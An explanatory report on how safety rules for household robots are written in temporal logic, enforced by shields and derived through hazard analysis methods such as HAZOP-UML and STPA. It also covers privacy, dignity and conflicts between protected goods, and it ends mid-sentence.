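# Where safety rules for household robots come from, and how complete they can be

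## What a safety specification for a household robot is

A household robot is a machine that does domestic work, such as cleaning, fetching or cooking, in a private home. Its safety specification is a set of rules stating what it must never do or must always ensure, precise enough for a person or a program to check. The designers of a robot vacuum cleaner can write most of these rules before the product ships, because they know almost everything it will do. The rules are harder to write for a robot that takes open-ended requests, because they have to cover jobs and rooms that its designers have never seen.

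Suppose a parent asks such a robot to make tea. The kitchen has a gas stove and a stovetop kettle. A toddler is playing on the floor with some pan lids, a dog is asleep in front of the sink, and someone used the cloth by the tap to wipe up after raw chicken that morning. The parent wanders in and out. The robot has to fill the kettle, light the stove, wait, pour, wipe up the drips and carry a mug to the next room. Most of these steps could hurt someone, even though each is easy to describe.

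ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that two international standards bodies publish for people who write product standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. The hot kettle is a hazard even in an empty kitchen. When the toddler can reach its handle, the situation is hazardous, and a scald would be the harm. The robot might tread on the dog, or trip over it while carrying a full kettle. Since a family will want the dog safe for its own sake, it is simplest to let "harm" mean injury or damage to anything the rules exist to protect.

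In the guide, ISO/IEC also use "safe" to mean protected from recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm, though many people take it to mean protected from all hazards. A safety specification has the same limit, because people can only write rules about hazards that somebody has recognized.

### Three rules in temporal logic

A babysitter would understand "Don't leave the stove unattended", but the rule is too loose for a program. Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about what holds always, eventually, or until something else happens. Its smallest parts are predicates, true-or-false statements about the world such as "the stove is on". A robot's afternoon can be described as a sequence of steps, each with a list of the predicates that are true at that step. A formula in linear temporal logic, a widely used variety, defines which of these sequences are acceptable. The language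 adds a few operators to ordinary logic. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) sets them out for robots: G (always), F (at some point in the future), X (at the next step) and U (until). The remaining symbols are → for "if … then", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not".

The stove rule is an invariant, a condition that must hold at every step:

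G(StoveOn → (AdultInKitchen ∨ RobotInKitchen))

In words, whenever the stove is on, an adult or the robot must be in the kitchen. The toddler's presence does not satisfy the rule. The robot may leave to look for milk while the water heats, provided the parent stays. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a framework for checking AI models' household plans against formulas, uses rules of the same form, one of which forbids the oven to be on while kitchen paper is nearby.

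A rule about the kettle is a conditional prohibition:

G(ChildNear → ¬CarryingHotKettle)

For example, a rule might forbid the robot from carrying a hot kettle whenever a child is near it. In an empty kitchen, the robot may carry the kettle anywhere. The formula doesn't define "near", so someone has to choose a distance. Signal temporal logic is related to linear temporal logic but works with measured quantities and clock times, so the rule's author can write the distance directly into the formula.

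The third rule concerns order. The robot must not reuse a dirty cloth until someone has cleaned it:

G(DirtyClothPutDown → (¬ClothInUse U ClothCleaned))

Whether the robot may pick up the cloth at four o'clock depends on what has happened to the cloth since breakfast, so the current state of the kitchen isn't enough to decide. The formula is also slightly stricter than the English sentence. The standard "until" operator, U, requires its second condition to come true eventually, so a robot that throws the cloth in the bin has broken the rule. Logicians have a weaker operator, usually written W, that drops this requirement. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses "safety specification" only for rules whose violations can always be detected after finitely many steps. The rule fits this definition if it is written with W, because the robot then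 breaks it at the moment it picks the dirty cloth up again. With U, leaving the cloth in the sink forever also breaks the rule, and an observer could never tell at any particular moment that this had happened.

None of these formulas sets a time limit. A rule that the stove must "eventually" be off allows it to stay on for days first. *SafeMind* (2025), a benchmark for household agents that run on language models, therefore treats time windows as a separate class of constraint, alongside forbidden states and required orderings. Its example of a time window is turning off the stove within two steps.

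### What a shield does with the rules

A shield is a component that checks the robot's proposed actions against the specification and blocks or replaces those that violate it. Alshiekh and colleagues developed shields for agents that learn by trial and error. They described placing the shield either before the agent, where it supplies a list of permitted actions, or after it, where it corrects bad choices. In both places the shield has to look ahead. For example, the robot must leave the kettle alone if the toddler could arrive before the robot could put it down again. Working this out requires a model of what may happen next, including how fast toddlers move. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes software that computes, for every action in every modelled state, the risk of ending up somewhere unsafe even if the agent behaves as carefully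 as possible afterwards. The software then rules out actions whose risk is above a threshold the user picks, which the sample code sets at 5% within 15 steps. The resulting guarantee can be a mathematical proof, but it covers only the model and the written rules. A shield that enforced all three tea rules perfectly would still allow the robot to set the kettle down against the sleeping dog or hand the toddler a mug of fresh tea, because no rule mentions dogs and a mug doesn't count as a kettle.

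### Why a home is not a factory cell

An industrial robot typically works in a cell, a closed-off area where it repeats a few operations on known parts. Engineers can list every object that enters the cell, train everyone who works near it, bolt the fixtures down, and approve each new task before it runs, but they can't do any of this in a kitchen.

Households regularly acquire new objects. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026, *Physical AI*) point out in their survey of robot learning that recognizing a new cup is not enough for a robot to work out how to grip it. Nor is it enough to predict whether the cup will crack under boiling water. The behaviour of people at home is also harder to control. Employers can control risk with training, protective procedures and equipment that workers have to use, but ISO/IEC warn that these controls might be missing in a home. In their guide, they ask the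 writers of standards to plan for readily predictable misuse, expressly including the behaviour of children, older people and people with disabilities.

Arrangements change as well, and the robot causes some of the changes. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a dissertation on robots whose plans other people can check, observes that a robot that moves things can invalidate the map it has just used. These changes can cause problems for shields. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies a key weakness in existing methods: designers fix the shield's model of its surroundings in advance and assume it is correct.

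A request can also involve an object that nobody recorded when the robot mapped the house, as when someone asks it to make tea and use the blue jug. Most methods that check language-model plans against formal rules need a person to list the rules by hand, which, according to *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), prevents their use in open-ended settings. The right rule can also depend on the job. The same paper contrasts a delivery robot, which should keep away from construction sites, with a disaster-response robot, for which that restriction may not make sense. Similarly, a ban on opening the medicine cabinet is sensible for a household robot in general, but not when someone has cut a finger and wants a plaster.

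General-purpose robots in late 2026 could do tasks of roughly this kind, but not dependably. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) describes Google DeepMind's model controlling a whole humanoid, which walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it in a bin on a bottom shelf. In other demonstrations, robots tie knots and seal a ziplock bag, and the planning model can carry a task through several minutes and hundreds of decisions. Google DeepMind is describing its own model here, and says that speed and precision need more work. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) call the more versatile robots "glitchy" and describe the humanoids that might tidy a home as prototypes. They cite a projection that manufacturers will ship around 82,000 humanoids of all kinds in 2026, up from about 2,500 in 2024. They also calculate that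 a robot making 10,000 movements a day would make 100 mistakes a day even if it acted as intended 99% of the time. They quote a Google DeepMind robotics director who expects robots in daily life in 5 to 10 years.

### How a rule can fail to protect

According to Quartey, a plan that a computer has proved correct is correct relative to three things: the specification, the grounding and the model of what actions do. Grounding means deciding from sensor data whether a predicate is true in the current scene. If the model of actions is wrong, the robot can drop the kettle when the model predicted its grip would hold, and better rules would not have helped much. The specification and the grounding leave three ways for the rules themselves to fail to protect the toddler.

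A rule may be missing because nobody thought of the hazard. The dog and the mug are examples, and so is the tea towel that the robot hangs over the oven door next to the flame. Such a gap is hard to notice from the shield's reports, because the shield only reports violations of the rules it has.

Someone may think of a hazard but state the rule for it incorrectly. A first attempt at the cloth rule might be G(ClothDirty → (¬ClothInUse U ClothCleaned)). Cloths get dirty while they are in use, so a robot that wipes up a spill breaks this rule by doing its job. Published rules can contain similar mistakes. One cooking example from Zhan and colleagues uses G(KnifeHeld → X Cut) and G(Cut → X KnifeDown) to express that a robot that picks up a knife should cut with it and then put it down. This works if KnifeHeld is true only at the instant the robot picks up the knife. If it stays true for as long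 as the robot holds the knife, then on the step after its first cut the robot must both cut again and have put the knife down.

The same researchers measured how often language models make mistakes of this sort. They gave the models household safety requirements in English, asked for formulas, and automatically tested whether the answers were logically equivalent to formulas written by human experts. GPT-5.5 produced an equivalent formula 71.4% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 76.4% and DeepSeek V3.1 84.5%. These three models made no grammatical errors, so a syntax check would have caught none of the bad formulas. Flat bans were comparatively easy. Conditional prohibitions, like the kettle rule, were much harder because the model has to identify the trigger and attach it to the right objects. A formula that fails the test is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be stricter than the original,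 but an error rate of roughly one in five makes these formulas a poor basis for a proof.

Finally, the rule may be right and the robot may misread a predicate. When the toddler crawls behind the table, out of the camera's view, ChildNear becomes false and the robot sets off with the kettle, still complying with its specification. Quartey traces one version of this mistake to a convention in planning software, which treats any fact missing from its list as false, even though failing to detect something is no evidence that it is absent. Some predicates are hard to evaluate even when the object is in plain view. An ordinary camera does not show that a kettle is hot, and completing every step of washing a cloth does not establish ClothCleaned; Gao and colleagues note that cleanliness "needs its own observable criterion". In Pranger and Könighofer's software, the user has to write the function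 that turns observations into states of the model, and any error in it affects the shield's decisions. Experiments in simulation can hide the problem because the simulator can supply the predicates' truth values, as it does for Zhan and colleagues.

The sections below are mainly about missing and misstated rules, because both depend on where the rules come from. Misread predicates are mostly a topic for research on robot perception.

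Safety rules for household robots can come from several sources. Engineers derive rules from hazard analysis, a systematic search for what could go wrong with a design, and committees write them into standards. Researchers compile rule libraries by hand or draw on knowledge bases of everyday facts, such as that knives are sharp. Language models propose rules for the scene in front of the robot, and can also generate them from photographs and injury records. Residents have their own rules, and a robot can infer others from demonstrations, corrections and failures. These sources differ in how people could verify their rules and in coverage, the share of relevant hazardous situations that the rules address.

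## What the rules must protect besides the human body

Whoever writes a safety specification has to decide what is worth protecting. The three tea rules protect people from burns, fire and food poisoning, but none of them would stop the robot from sending video of the kitchen to its manufacturer. Measuring coverage would not reveal the omission, because coverage is relative to a stated scope, and a rule set with no privacy rules can be complete if its scope leaves out privacy. The choice of what to protect also affects every method of finding rules. Engineers doing a hazard analysis look for ways a design could cause the harms on their list, and hospital injury records contain only injuries.

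Besides human bodies, a household's list of what to protect might include animals, property, privacy, dignity, autonomy and emotional wellbeing. Hygiene should also be listed separately, even though it protects human bodies, because the illness comes long after the robot's mistake and a rule author who thinks only of burns and collisions will miss it.

### Animals, property and hygiene

Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, a position paper from the University of California, Berkeley, want a household robot to avoid harming people, animals, property and itself. They note that ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal-care robots, also covers domestic animals and property where relevant. In one of their examples a robot carries a hot drink past a person or a dog and must not spill it on either. The kettle rule needs only small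 changes to cover the dog and the mug:

G((ChildNear ∨ DogNear) → ¬CarryingHotLiquid)

This is as easy to check as the original. Other dangers to animals need separate rules. For example, the robot should check the washing machine drum for a sleeping cat before it starts a wash. "Animal" also needs a definition, because a robot that is forbidden to harm any animal can't set a mousetrap.

As an example of a risk to property, Tsai and colleagues describe a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of a table. A robot can move the lamp without its arm touching anything else and still drag the pitcher to the floor. A rule that the robot may move the lamp only when its cord is free would prevent this. If the robot can't see the cord, the researchers would have it look from another angle, ask someone, or leave the lamp where it is. A general ban on damaging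 property is much harder to write, because household jobs often require damage, such as breaking eggs, cutting up cardboard boxes or throwing out old newspapers. A child's drawing on the back of an envelope may also look like rubbish to someone who doesn't know the child. The rule therefore needs a list of valued objects or a cautious default, such as asking before throwing away anything with handwriting on it.

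Hygiene rules such as the cloth rule are easy to write but hard to connect to the actual state of objects. Tsai and colleagues propose a way to test them. A robot wipes up washable paint with a dark cloth and is interrupted while rinsing it. Later, someone asks the robot to wipe a pale chair. The experimenters keep the final scene the same, vary whether the robot verified the cleaning, abandoned it or only recorded it as complete, and measure how much paint gets onto white fabric. Food adds rules about time, such as throwing away cooked chicken that has been out of the fridge for more than two hours, and rules about particular people. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. That rule is short, but to follow it the robot has to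 know who is eating and what is in the food.

### Privacy

A rule about cameras can be quite precise if it refers to places:

G(BathroomOccupied → ¬FilmingBathroom)

A robot has to look at a person to find out whether they are undressed, so it can't reliably obey a ban on filming undressed people, even though such a ban sounds closer to what people want.

A robot's microphones can pick up private conversations, such as a resident's phone call to her doctor while the robot is washing up beside her. The specification could forbid the robot from sending sound out of the house unless someone has addressed it, and could require it to erase recordings within a day. A program can check both rules, but it has to monitor the network connection and the storage, because a shield that checks only arm movements would miss every violation.

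Suppose the robot gets stuck on a jammed drawer and one of the manufacturer's employees takes control remotely, seeing the bedroom through its cameras. The specification might allow this only when a resident has agreed and a warning light is on. With ∧ for "and", the rule is:

G(OperatorConnected → (ResidentAgreed ∧ WarningLightOn))

The robot's answers to visitors are the hardest of these cases. A rule might ban the robot from naming anyone's medical conditions, and a word filter could enforce it. But if a neighbour asked where the resident was, the robot could still answer that she will be back from the oncology ward at four, which suggests that she has cancer without naming it. Declining to answer can also reveal an illness, if the robot declines only when somebody is ill. To detect that, a checker would have to compare the robot's answer with the one it would have given had she been well.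 A formula in linear temporal logic applies to one sequence of events at a time, so it can't express this comparison.

### Dignity, autonomy and emotional harm

A robot is helping a man with Parkinson's disease eat dinner, and it wipes his chin without asking while his grandchildren watch. It has not injured him, but he may well mind this more than a broken plate. The rule "Ask before touching his face, and stop if he says no" can be checked, but no sensor reading would settle whether the robot had followed the rule "Treat him with respect." Autonomy is also hard to protect with a checkable rule. If he refuses to do his exercises, a rule can forbid the robot to mention them again for two hours. That limits nagging, but the robot could still bring them up every two hours.

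Emotional harm is now a concern with commercial robots. China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reports that the Chinese company UBTech had taken more than 13,361 pre-orders for a series of lifelike companion humanoids by early July. The company says the robots recognize over 20 emotions. It markets them for "emotional companionship" but insists that they are not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners. A widower might buy one and gradually stop answering his sister's calls. A specification can require the robot to admit that it is a robot whenever he asks, and a program could check this from transcripts. A specification could also forbid the robot from claiming to have missed him, if a language model classifies its sentences. But he could become dependent over months without the robot ever breaking a rule. A cap on hours of conversation would be checkable but rather crude,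 because it would treat him the same as a bedridden woman who talks to the robot all day and to her family more than before.

### Ethical hazard analysis

The harms in the last two groups are easy to overlook because nothing breaks. BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, applies an engineering approach to these harms, in which designers identify ethical hazards, assess the risks and reduce them. Its first edition, in 2016, listed 20 ethical hazards and risks. The British standards body, BSI (2023), describes ethical hazards as broader than physical ones because they include psychological and social hazards. The guide leaves safety requirements to other standards, but the two subjects overlap. The trade article *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* notes that most physical hazards can also cause fear and stress.

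Designers can't tell from a list of ethical hazards which ones a particular robot has. *X-HAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2025) notes that BS 8611 stresses the importance of identifying ethical hazards but doesn't describe a process for doing so. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed a process adapted from HAZOP, an established safety method in which a team applies a fixed set of guide words to a design.

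EHAZOP starts with a description of the robot that people without technical training can follow. The participants choose one of the robot's functions, part of its physical design, or the amount of autonomy it has in some function. They apply eight guide words to it: more, less, early, late, opposite, different, in addition and never. Each stands for a departure from what the user expects, so a guide word and a function together make a "what if?" question. For a robot that reminds someone to take their medication, "more" gives the question "What if the reminders came more often than the user expected?" The participants discuss whether this could cause ethical harm, for instance by leading the user to treat the robot as an authority. They record any hazard they find and go on to the next guide word. Some combinations make no sense and others can be read in several ways, so the questions serve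 mainly to start discussions.

The first trial used Ari, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen, in the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House. Five university researchers examined three functions: the medication reminder, an offer to call a relative when the robot detects that the user is lonely, and a suggestion to stretch after a long period without movement. Thirteen pupils aged 13 to 17 later examined the same functions at a school, using a smaller robot called Pepper.

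The *X-HAZOP* paper combines the findings into a table of 16 entries. They include a user who has forgotten agreeing to the monitoring and one who begins to see their own facial expressions as a problem. Three entries describe hazards missing from BS 8611. One is erosion of confidence, in which the robot's prompts persuade people that they wanted company, contrary to what they believed. Another is cultural flattening, in which someone from a culture that values stillness might take the exercise prompts as a sign of how they ought to live and lose touch with their own customs. In the third, the robot offers company as a remedy for a bad mood, which may change what the user associates with seeing other people.

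These findings suggest that the method can reveal hazards missing from a published list. They don't show that it does so better than an ordinary discussion, because the researchers didn't compare the two. Their evidence on this is a questionnaire after the school workshop, in which 75% of respondents thought they would have missed at least one hazard without EHAZOP. Both groups ran short of time and used only some of the guide words. The researchers chose the school to reach young people, and neither workshop was designed to recruit the older or frail people who would live with a robot like Ari. This matters because the pupils noticed the problem of cultural differences faster than the academics did, which Menon and colleagues attribute partly to the makeup of the groups.

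Turning an entry in the table into a rule also takes further work. The case of the user who has forgotten giving consent suggests a fairly good rule. Software will normally keep ResidentAgreed true from the day of installation, so the specification could make the agreement lapse after a week unless the robot asks again. There is no obvious formula for the person who has grown self-conscious about her face. The manufacturer could remove the function that reads expressions, or leave it off until she asks for it, but these are decisions about the product and don't involve a shield.

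### The dispute over scope

Some researchers, including Tsai and colleagues, limit specifications to physical harm and explicitly leave out privacy and wider social harms unless they lead the robot to cause physical harm. One advantage is that experimenters can settle disagreements by observing physical outcomes, such as whether a pitcher fell or how much paint got on the fabric. But this scope produces some odd results. If a robot tells a stranger at the door that an elderly woman is alone upstairs, and he goes up and robs her, the robot's remark probably falls outside the specification because the robot itself caused no physical harm. Yet Tsai and colleagues also want a homeowner's ban on the robot entering a room to hold when a guest asks it to go in. The homeowner's reason may well be privacy, but the rule works the same way whatever the reason.

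The opposing view is that residents care about privacy and dignity, so a specification that omits them addresses the wrong problem. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Two small workshops can't show how people would rank a camera in the bathroom against a scalded hand. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, while social and ethical aspects received less attention. The review shows what researchers have studied, which may differ from what residents want.

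The argument from testability is also weaker than it looks, at least for privacy. Several privacy rules are easier to check than the hygiene rules that everyone would accept as physical. For example, a network log can show whether sound left the house, but an ordinary camera cannot show whether a cloth is free of bacteria. The argument is stronger against rules about respect and dependence, because the available tests for those measure something else, such as the number of reminders.

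The questions in ASIMOV, a benchmark by Sermanet and colleagues, mainly concern whether an instruction to a robot is undesirable, not just whether it would cause physical harm. The reference answers come from human votes. Sermanet and colleagues chose desirability because it includes people's preferences and comes in degrees, whereas injury either happens or doesn't. They accept that desirability is subjective and varies with context and between individuals. Using it lets one benchmark cover insults, spoiled food and chainsaws. But the answers record people's opinions, and the label "undesirable" doesn't identify which good was at stake, which anyone ranking privacy against safety would need to know.

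The Chinese government is trying to write this wider scope into law. On 2 December 2026 its industry ministry announced a consultation on a planned mandatory national standard for the ethical design of humanoid robots. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, list the intended requirements. While it is on, a robot would have to keep reminding people that it is a robot. It would need the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact, and it would need a single control that switches off its emotional mode. Its privacy protections would turn on automatically in private settings. It would encrypt biometric data and delete stored data within set time limits. The standard would also restrict excessive emotional companionship and forbid robots to encourage emotional dependence. According to Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a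 one-click off switch for emotions*, the ministry plans nine mandatory standards for humanoids, including separate ones on electrical safety, mechanical safety and sensitive personal data. UBTech, which sells the companion robots, is among the companies helping to draft the ethics standard.

An inspector could test most of these requirements by pressing the button, listening for the reminder and reading the deletion log. Nobody could test a limit on "excessive" companionship until the standard defines "excessive." Two days earlier, China's science ministry issued separate guidelines, summarized in Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). They call on developers of robots for children, older people and people with disabilities to prevent over-reliance and emotional manipulation, but they also don't define how much reliance is too much.

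### When two protected goods conflict

The more things the rules protect, the more often those protections conflict, even when all the harms are physical. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller took the liquid into account, the arm stopped in 0.87 seconds and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees. If a person steps in front of a robot carrying a full container, a quick stop may spill the liquid on them, but a slower stop may come too late to avoid hitting them. The researchers would have the robot avoid the person first and then limit the spill, and they call for explicit priority rules for such cases.

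Privacy and safety can conflict more stubbornly. Take a woman of 84 who has fallen twice this year and lives with a household robot. Her daughter wants the robot to watch her whenever she is alone. She doesn't want a camera in the bathroom. Someone writes both wishes into the specification:

G(BathroomOccupied → ¬FilmingBathroom)

G(WomanAlone → RobotWatchingHer)

Both rules are reasonable and checkable. But if the robot can only watch with its camera, it must break one of them every time she goes to the bathroom alone. A shield that looks ahead makes this worse, because it can keep both rules only by making sure she never goes in alone. It may therefore make the robot stand in the doorway, which nobody asked for and which takes away more of her autonomy than the camera would.

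The specification therefore has to include an order of priority. If safety always comes before privacy, the camera stays on during every visit, because the chance of a fall is never zero. If privacy always comes first, she could lie on the floor until somebody happens to call round. Most families would want something in between. The robot could wait outside with its camera off and listen for a shout. After 15 minutes it would knock, and it could use the camera only if she called for help or didn't answer. With W, the weaker form of "until", the rule is:

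G(EntersBathroom → (¬FilmingBathroom W (CallsForHelp ∨ NoAnswerToKnock ∨ LeavesBathroom)))

This replaces both earlier rules for the bathroom. It still reduces her privacy, because the robot is listening. She also needs to know how it works. The *X-HAZOP* table includes a user who believes the robot is monitoring them when it is not. Someone who believed that might stop wearing an alarm pendant. The Chinese plan's automatic protection in private settings would have the same problem. Xinhua's list includes no exception for emergencies, so the standard's writers would have to decide whether to add one.

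If a specification doesn't rank its rules, what the robot does when they conflict may depend on which check a programmer happened to put first, or on how a language model interprets the situation on that occasion. Two robots with identical rules could then behave in opposite ways outside the same bathroom, and an inspector with a copy of the rules couldn't tell which one had malfunctioned.

A ranking may not be enough either. Sermanet and colleagues begin their paper with Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround", whose robot obeys three ranked laws. The robot is ordered to a pool of fuel, but danger there drives it back, and it ends up running in circles even though the law about obeying orders outranks the one about protecting itself. Besides a ranking, the woman's robot needs to know how many minutes to wait before knocking. A shorter wait means more needless knocking, while a longer one means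 more time on the floor if she falls. Engineers can estimate how often each would happen, but choosing the wait requires a judgement about how much privacy is worth, and she and her daughter may disagree.

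## Deriving requirements from hazard analysis

Once a family has decided what its robot must protect, and in what order, somebody still has to work out how the robot could do harm. Safety engineers do this with hazard analysis, usually starting before the robot is built. They use a description of the system to derive requirements, such as "the robot shall weigh the kettle before lighting the stove". Some requirements concern hardware, while those that restrict behaviour can go into the safety specification.

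The methods differ mainly in what analysts look for. Analysts use HAZOP-UML to find departures from the planned job, STPA to find commands that are dangerous in some circumstances, and Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis to find things the robot will meet that have nothing to do with its job.

### HAZOP-UML

HAZOP, the method that EHAZOP adapts, comes from the chemical industry of the 1970s. Analysts there apply the guide words to quantities in a plant, such as temperature or flow. Applying "reverse" to "flow", for example, describes liquid running backwards through a pipe.

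A robot has no obvious list of quantities to start from. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) takes them from diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), which software engineers use to describe what a system should do. One type of diagram shows use cases, the jobs that the robot does for somebody. Each use case has conditions that must hold before, after or throughout the job. If the job is making tea, the kettle must contain water before the robot starts, the burner must be off after it finishes, and the kettle must be out of the toddler's reach throughout.

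The analyst applies six guide words to every condition: no, other than, as well as, part of, early and late. "No" means that the robot never checks the condition. If the condition is "the kettle contains water", the robot might light the stove under an empty kettle. "Other than" means that the robot gets the answer wrong, for instance by believing that the burner is off when it is lit. "As well as" means that the robot judges the condition correctly but something unexpected is also true. For example, the kettle is out of the toddler's reach, but the dog is lying where the robot is about to step. An example of "late" is a robot that turns the burner off a minute after lifting the kettle, leaving the flame burning next to a hanging tea towel.

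Sequence diagrams show the messages that pass between people and the robot, in order. A message can be a spoken request, a push on a handle or the handing over of a mug. The analyst varies each message's order, timing, contents, sender and receiver, and any condition attached to it. If the robot pours before it puts the mug down, boiling water runs over the worktop. If it pours "more" than it should, the mug overflows. Applying "other than" to the receiver of the mug produces the case where the robot hands hot tea to the toddler. The three tea rules in the first section missed this case, but an analyst working down the list would reach it almost mechanically.

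For each deviation that makes sense, the analyst fills in a row of a table with its effects, severity and possible causes, and recommends a remedy. One of Guiochet's examples comes from MIRAS, a motorized walking frame that helps patients in care centres to stand up, walk and sit down. Before the frame lifts a patient, its battery must hold enough charge to help them sit down again. Under the guide word "no", this condition is not met, so the frame starts lifting on a low battery and stops partway, and the patient may fall. The analyst recommends calculating the worst-case power consumption in advance and relying only on the lower bound of the battery estimate.

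Guiochet reports on three projects. In each, one analyst did most of the analysis, a colleague revised it, and experts on the robot checked the results. The table adds together the deviations from use cases and from messages.

| Robot | Conditions and messages | Deviations considered | Deviations the analyst could interpret | Deviations with a recommendation | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile factory robot with an arm (PHRIENDS) | 130 | 1,694 | 768 | 394 | 21 |
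| Walking frame (MIRAS) | 97 | 993 | 297 | 157 | 16 |
| Robot that carries parts in a factory (SAPHARI) | 176 | 2,520 | 152 | 86 | 28 |

Each study took less than half a month of one person's time, so the method is practical for a robot with about a dozen jobs. The number of deviations doesn't reliably show how thorough an analysis was. The SAPHARI analyst could interpret only 6% of the deviations, compared with 45% for PHRIENDS, but still produced the longest list of hazards.

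A safety analyst and the project's roboticists had also held a workshop on the walking frame, where they tried to think of hazards without going through the diagrams. They found 6 hazards, and HAZOP-UML found those 6 and 10 more. One of the 10, that the frame could get in the way of medical staff during an emergency, came up only once, in the analysis of a use case. This is fairly good evidence that guide words add something to ordinary discussion. But the full list of 16 is what HAZOP-UML found, so the comparison cannot reveal a hazard that both approaches missed.

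Guiochet does not claim that the method finds every hazard. It covers only those connected with the robot's tasks and leaves electrocution and explosion to existing standards. The diagrams also leave out conditions such as poor light. A robot that makes tea safely at noon might fail to see a toddler at dusk, but the table would put both cases in the same row.

### STPA

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find accidents that can happen even when no part is broken. The kettle, stove and gripper might all work correctly, and the robot could still scald the toddler by pouring at the wrong moment. STPA therefore focuses on commands, the feedback that informs them, and when those commands are dangerous.

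The analysts begin with losses, the outcomes everyone wants to avoid: an injury to a person, an injury to the dog, or a kitchen fire. Next they list the states of the whole system that could lead to a loss, such as hot water within the toddler's reach or a lit burner that nobody is watching. STPA calls these states hazards, although they are closer to what this report calls hazardous situations.

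Then they draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and who receives which information. The parent makes requests of the robot and can tell it to stop. The robot's planner commands the arm, the wheels and the stove knob, while cameras and force sensors send data back to it. The toddler gives no commands but can change the scene at any time.

The central step is to find unsafe control actions. For every command, the analysts ask whether harm could follow if the robot failed to give it, gave it when it shouldn't, gave it too early or too late, or stopped it too soon or continued it for too long. If the robot never gives the command to turn off the burner, the flame stays on. If "pour" goes on too long, the mug overflows. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, list five parts that a complete entry needs: the source of the command,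 the type of error, the command itself, the context and a link to a hazard. Here is one for the kettle:

*The robot's planner* (source) *gives* (type) *the command to let go of the kettle* (command) *while the kettle is hot and within the toddler's reach* (context), *which exposes her to hot water* (hazard).

The analysts then ask how a well-designed robot could come to leave a hot kettle within a toddler's reach. The camera may have lost sight of the toddler behind the table, and the robot treated her as having left. The robot may have data on her height but have failed to detect the stool beside the worktop. Or the parent may have pointed to the coffee table and said "just put it there". Finally, the analysts write a constraint that rules out the unsafe action: the robot must not let go of a hot kettle where a child could reach it.

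### From the constraint to a formula

A direct translation into temporal logic is:

G((LetsGoOfKettle ∧ KettleHot) → KettleOutOfReach)

A shield can check this before every release. But the rule only looks at the instant when the gripper opens. If the toddler drags the stool across a minute later and climbs up, the robot has still obeyed it. The hazard is hot water within her reach, at whatever time that happens, so the condition should last until the kettle has cooled:

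G((LetsGoOfKettle ∧ KettleHot) → (KettleOutOfReach W KettleCool))

This version goes too far in another direction. If the parent picks up the kettle and carries it to the coffee table, the robot has broken its rule without doing anything. An exception solves this:

G((LetsGoOfKettle ∧ KettleHot) → (KettleOutOfReach W (KettleCool ∨ AdultTakesKettle)))

A shield that looks ahead will now let the robot put the kettle down only where the toddler could not reach it even after fetching the stool.

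The causes found earlier affect how the predicates should be defined. KettleOutOfReach has to allow for furniture that a child can climb on, and might require 40 centimetres between the handle and the edge of the worktop. If the designers define it by where any child in the household could reach, the robot doesn't need to know where the toddler is, so losing sight of her no longer matters. The formula doesn't need to change to handle the parent's instruction to use the coffee table, because the shield would already block the release, but the robot should explain why it is still holding the kettle.

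This method also records why the rule exists. The formula traces back to an unsafe control action, which traces back to a hazard and a loss. When the toddler is twelve and her parents want to relax the rule, they can see what it was for. But the derivation covers only one command. The analysts would have to repeat it for letting go of the mug, and again for tipping the kettle.

### What STPA found in a clinic

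*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a robot that touches frail people, as a household robot might. The robot, MammoBot, has two arms that hold a patient with a weak upper body in position for a breast X-ray. Radiographers can't do this themselves because of the radiation. With help from radiographers, radiologists and a spinal injuries charity, the researchers divided the procedure into eight stages. They examined each stage with SHARD, a HAZOP-like method for computer-based systems, using the guide words omission, commission, early, late and value. They then used STPA to look for unsafe actions by the radiographer and the patient.

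The radiographer might trigger the X-ray before checking that the patient's posture was steady, or the patient might move before the arms had returned to a safe position. The researchers also listed seven errors that could occur at any stage, such as misreading a status display or trusting the automation too much. Many of the hazards came from bad timing and misunderstandings, even though every component was working. Something similar could happen in the kitchen if the robot asks whether it may leave the kettle on the table and the parent, reading a message, says yes without listening.

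The project had started with 19 requirements. The two analyses led the researchers to tighten all 19 and add 8 more. They attribute four of the changes and three of the additions to STPA alone. These figures don't show that STPA finds things SHARD can't, because the researchers deliberately used STPA only for human errors and did not repeat the technical faults. Several of the new requirements are easy to express in temporal logic. One keeps the X-ray locked until four conditions hold together:

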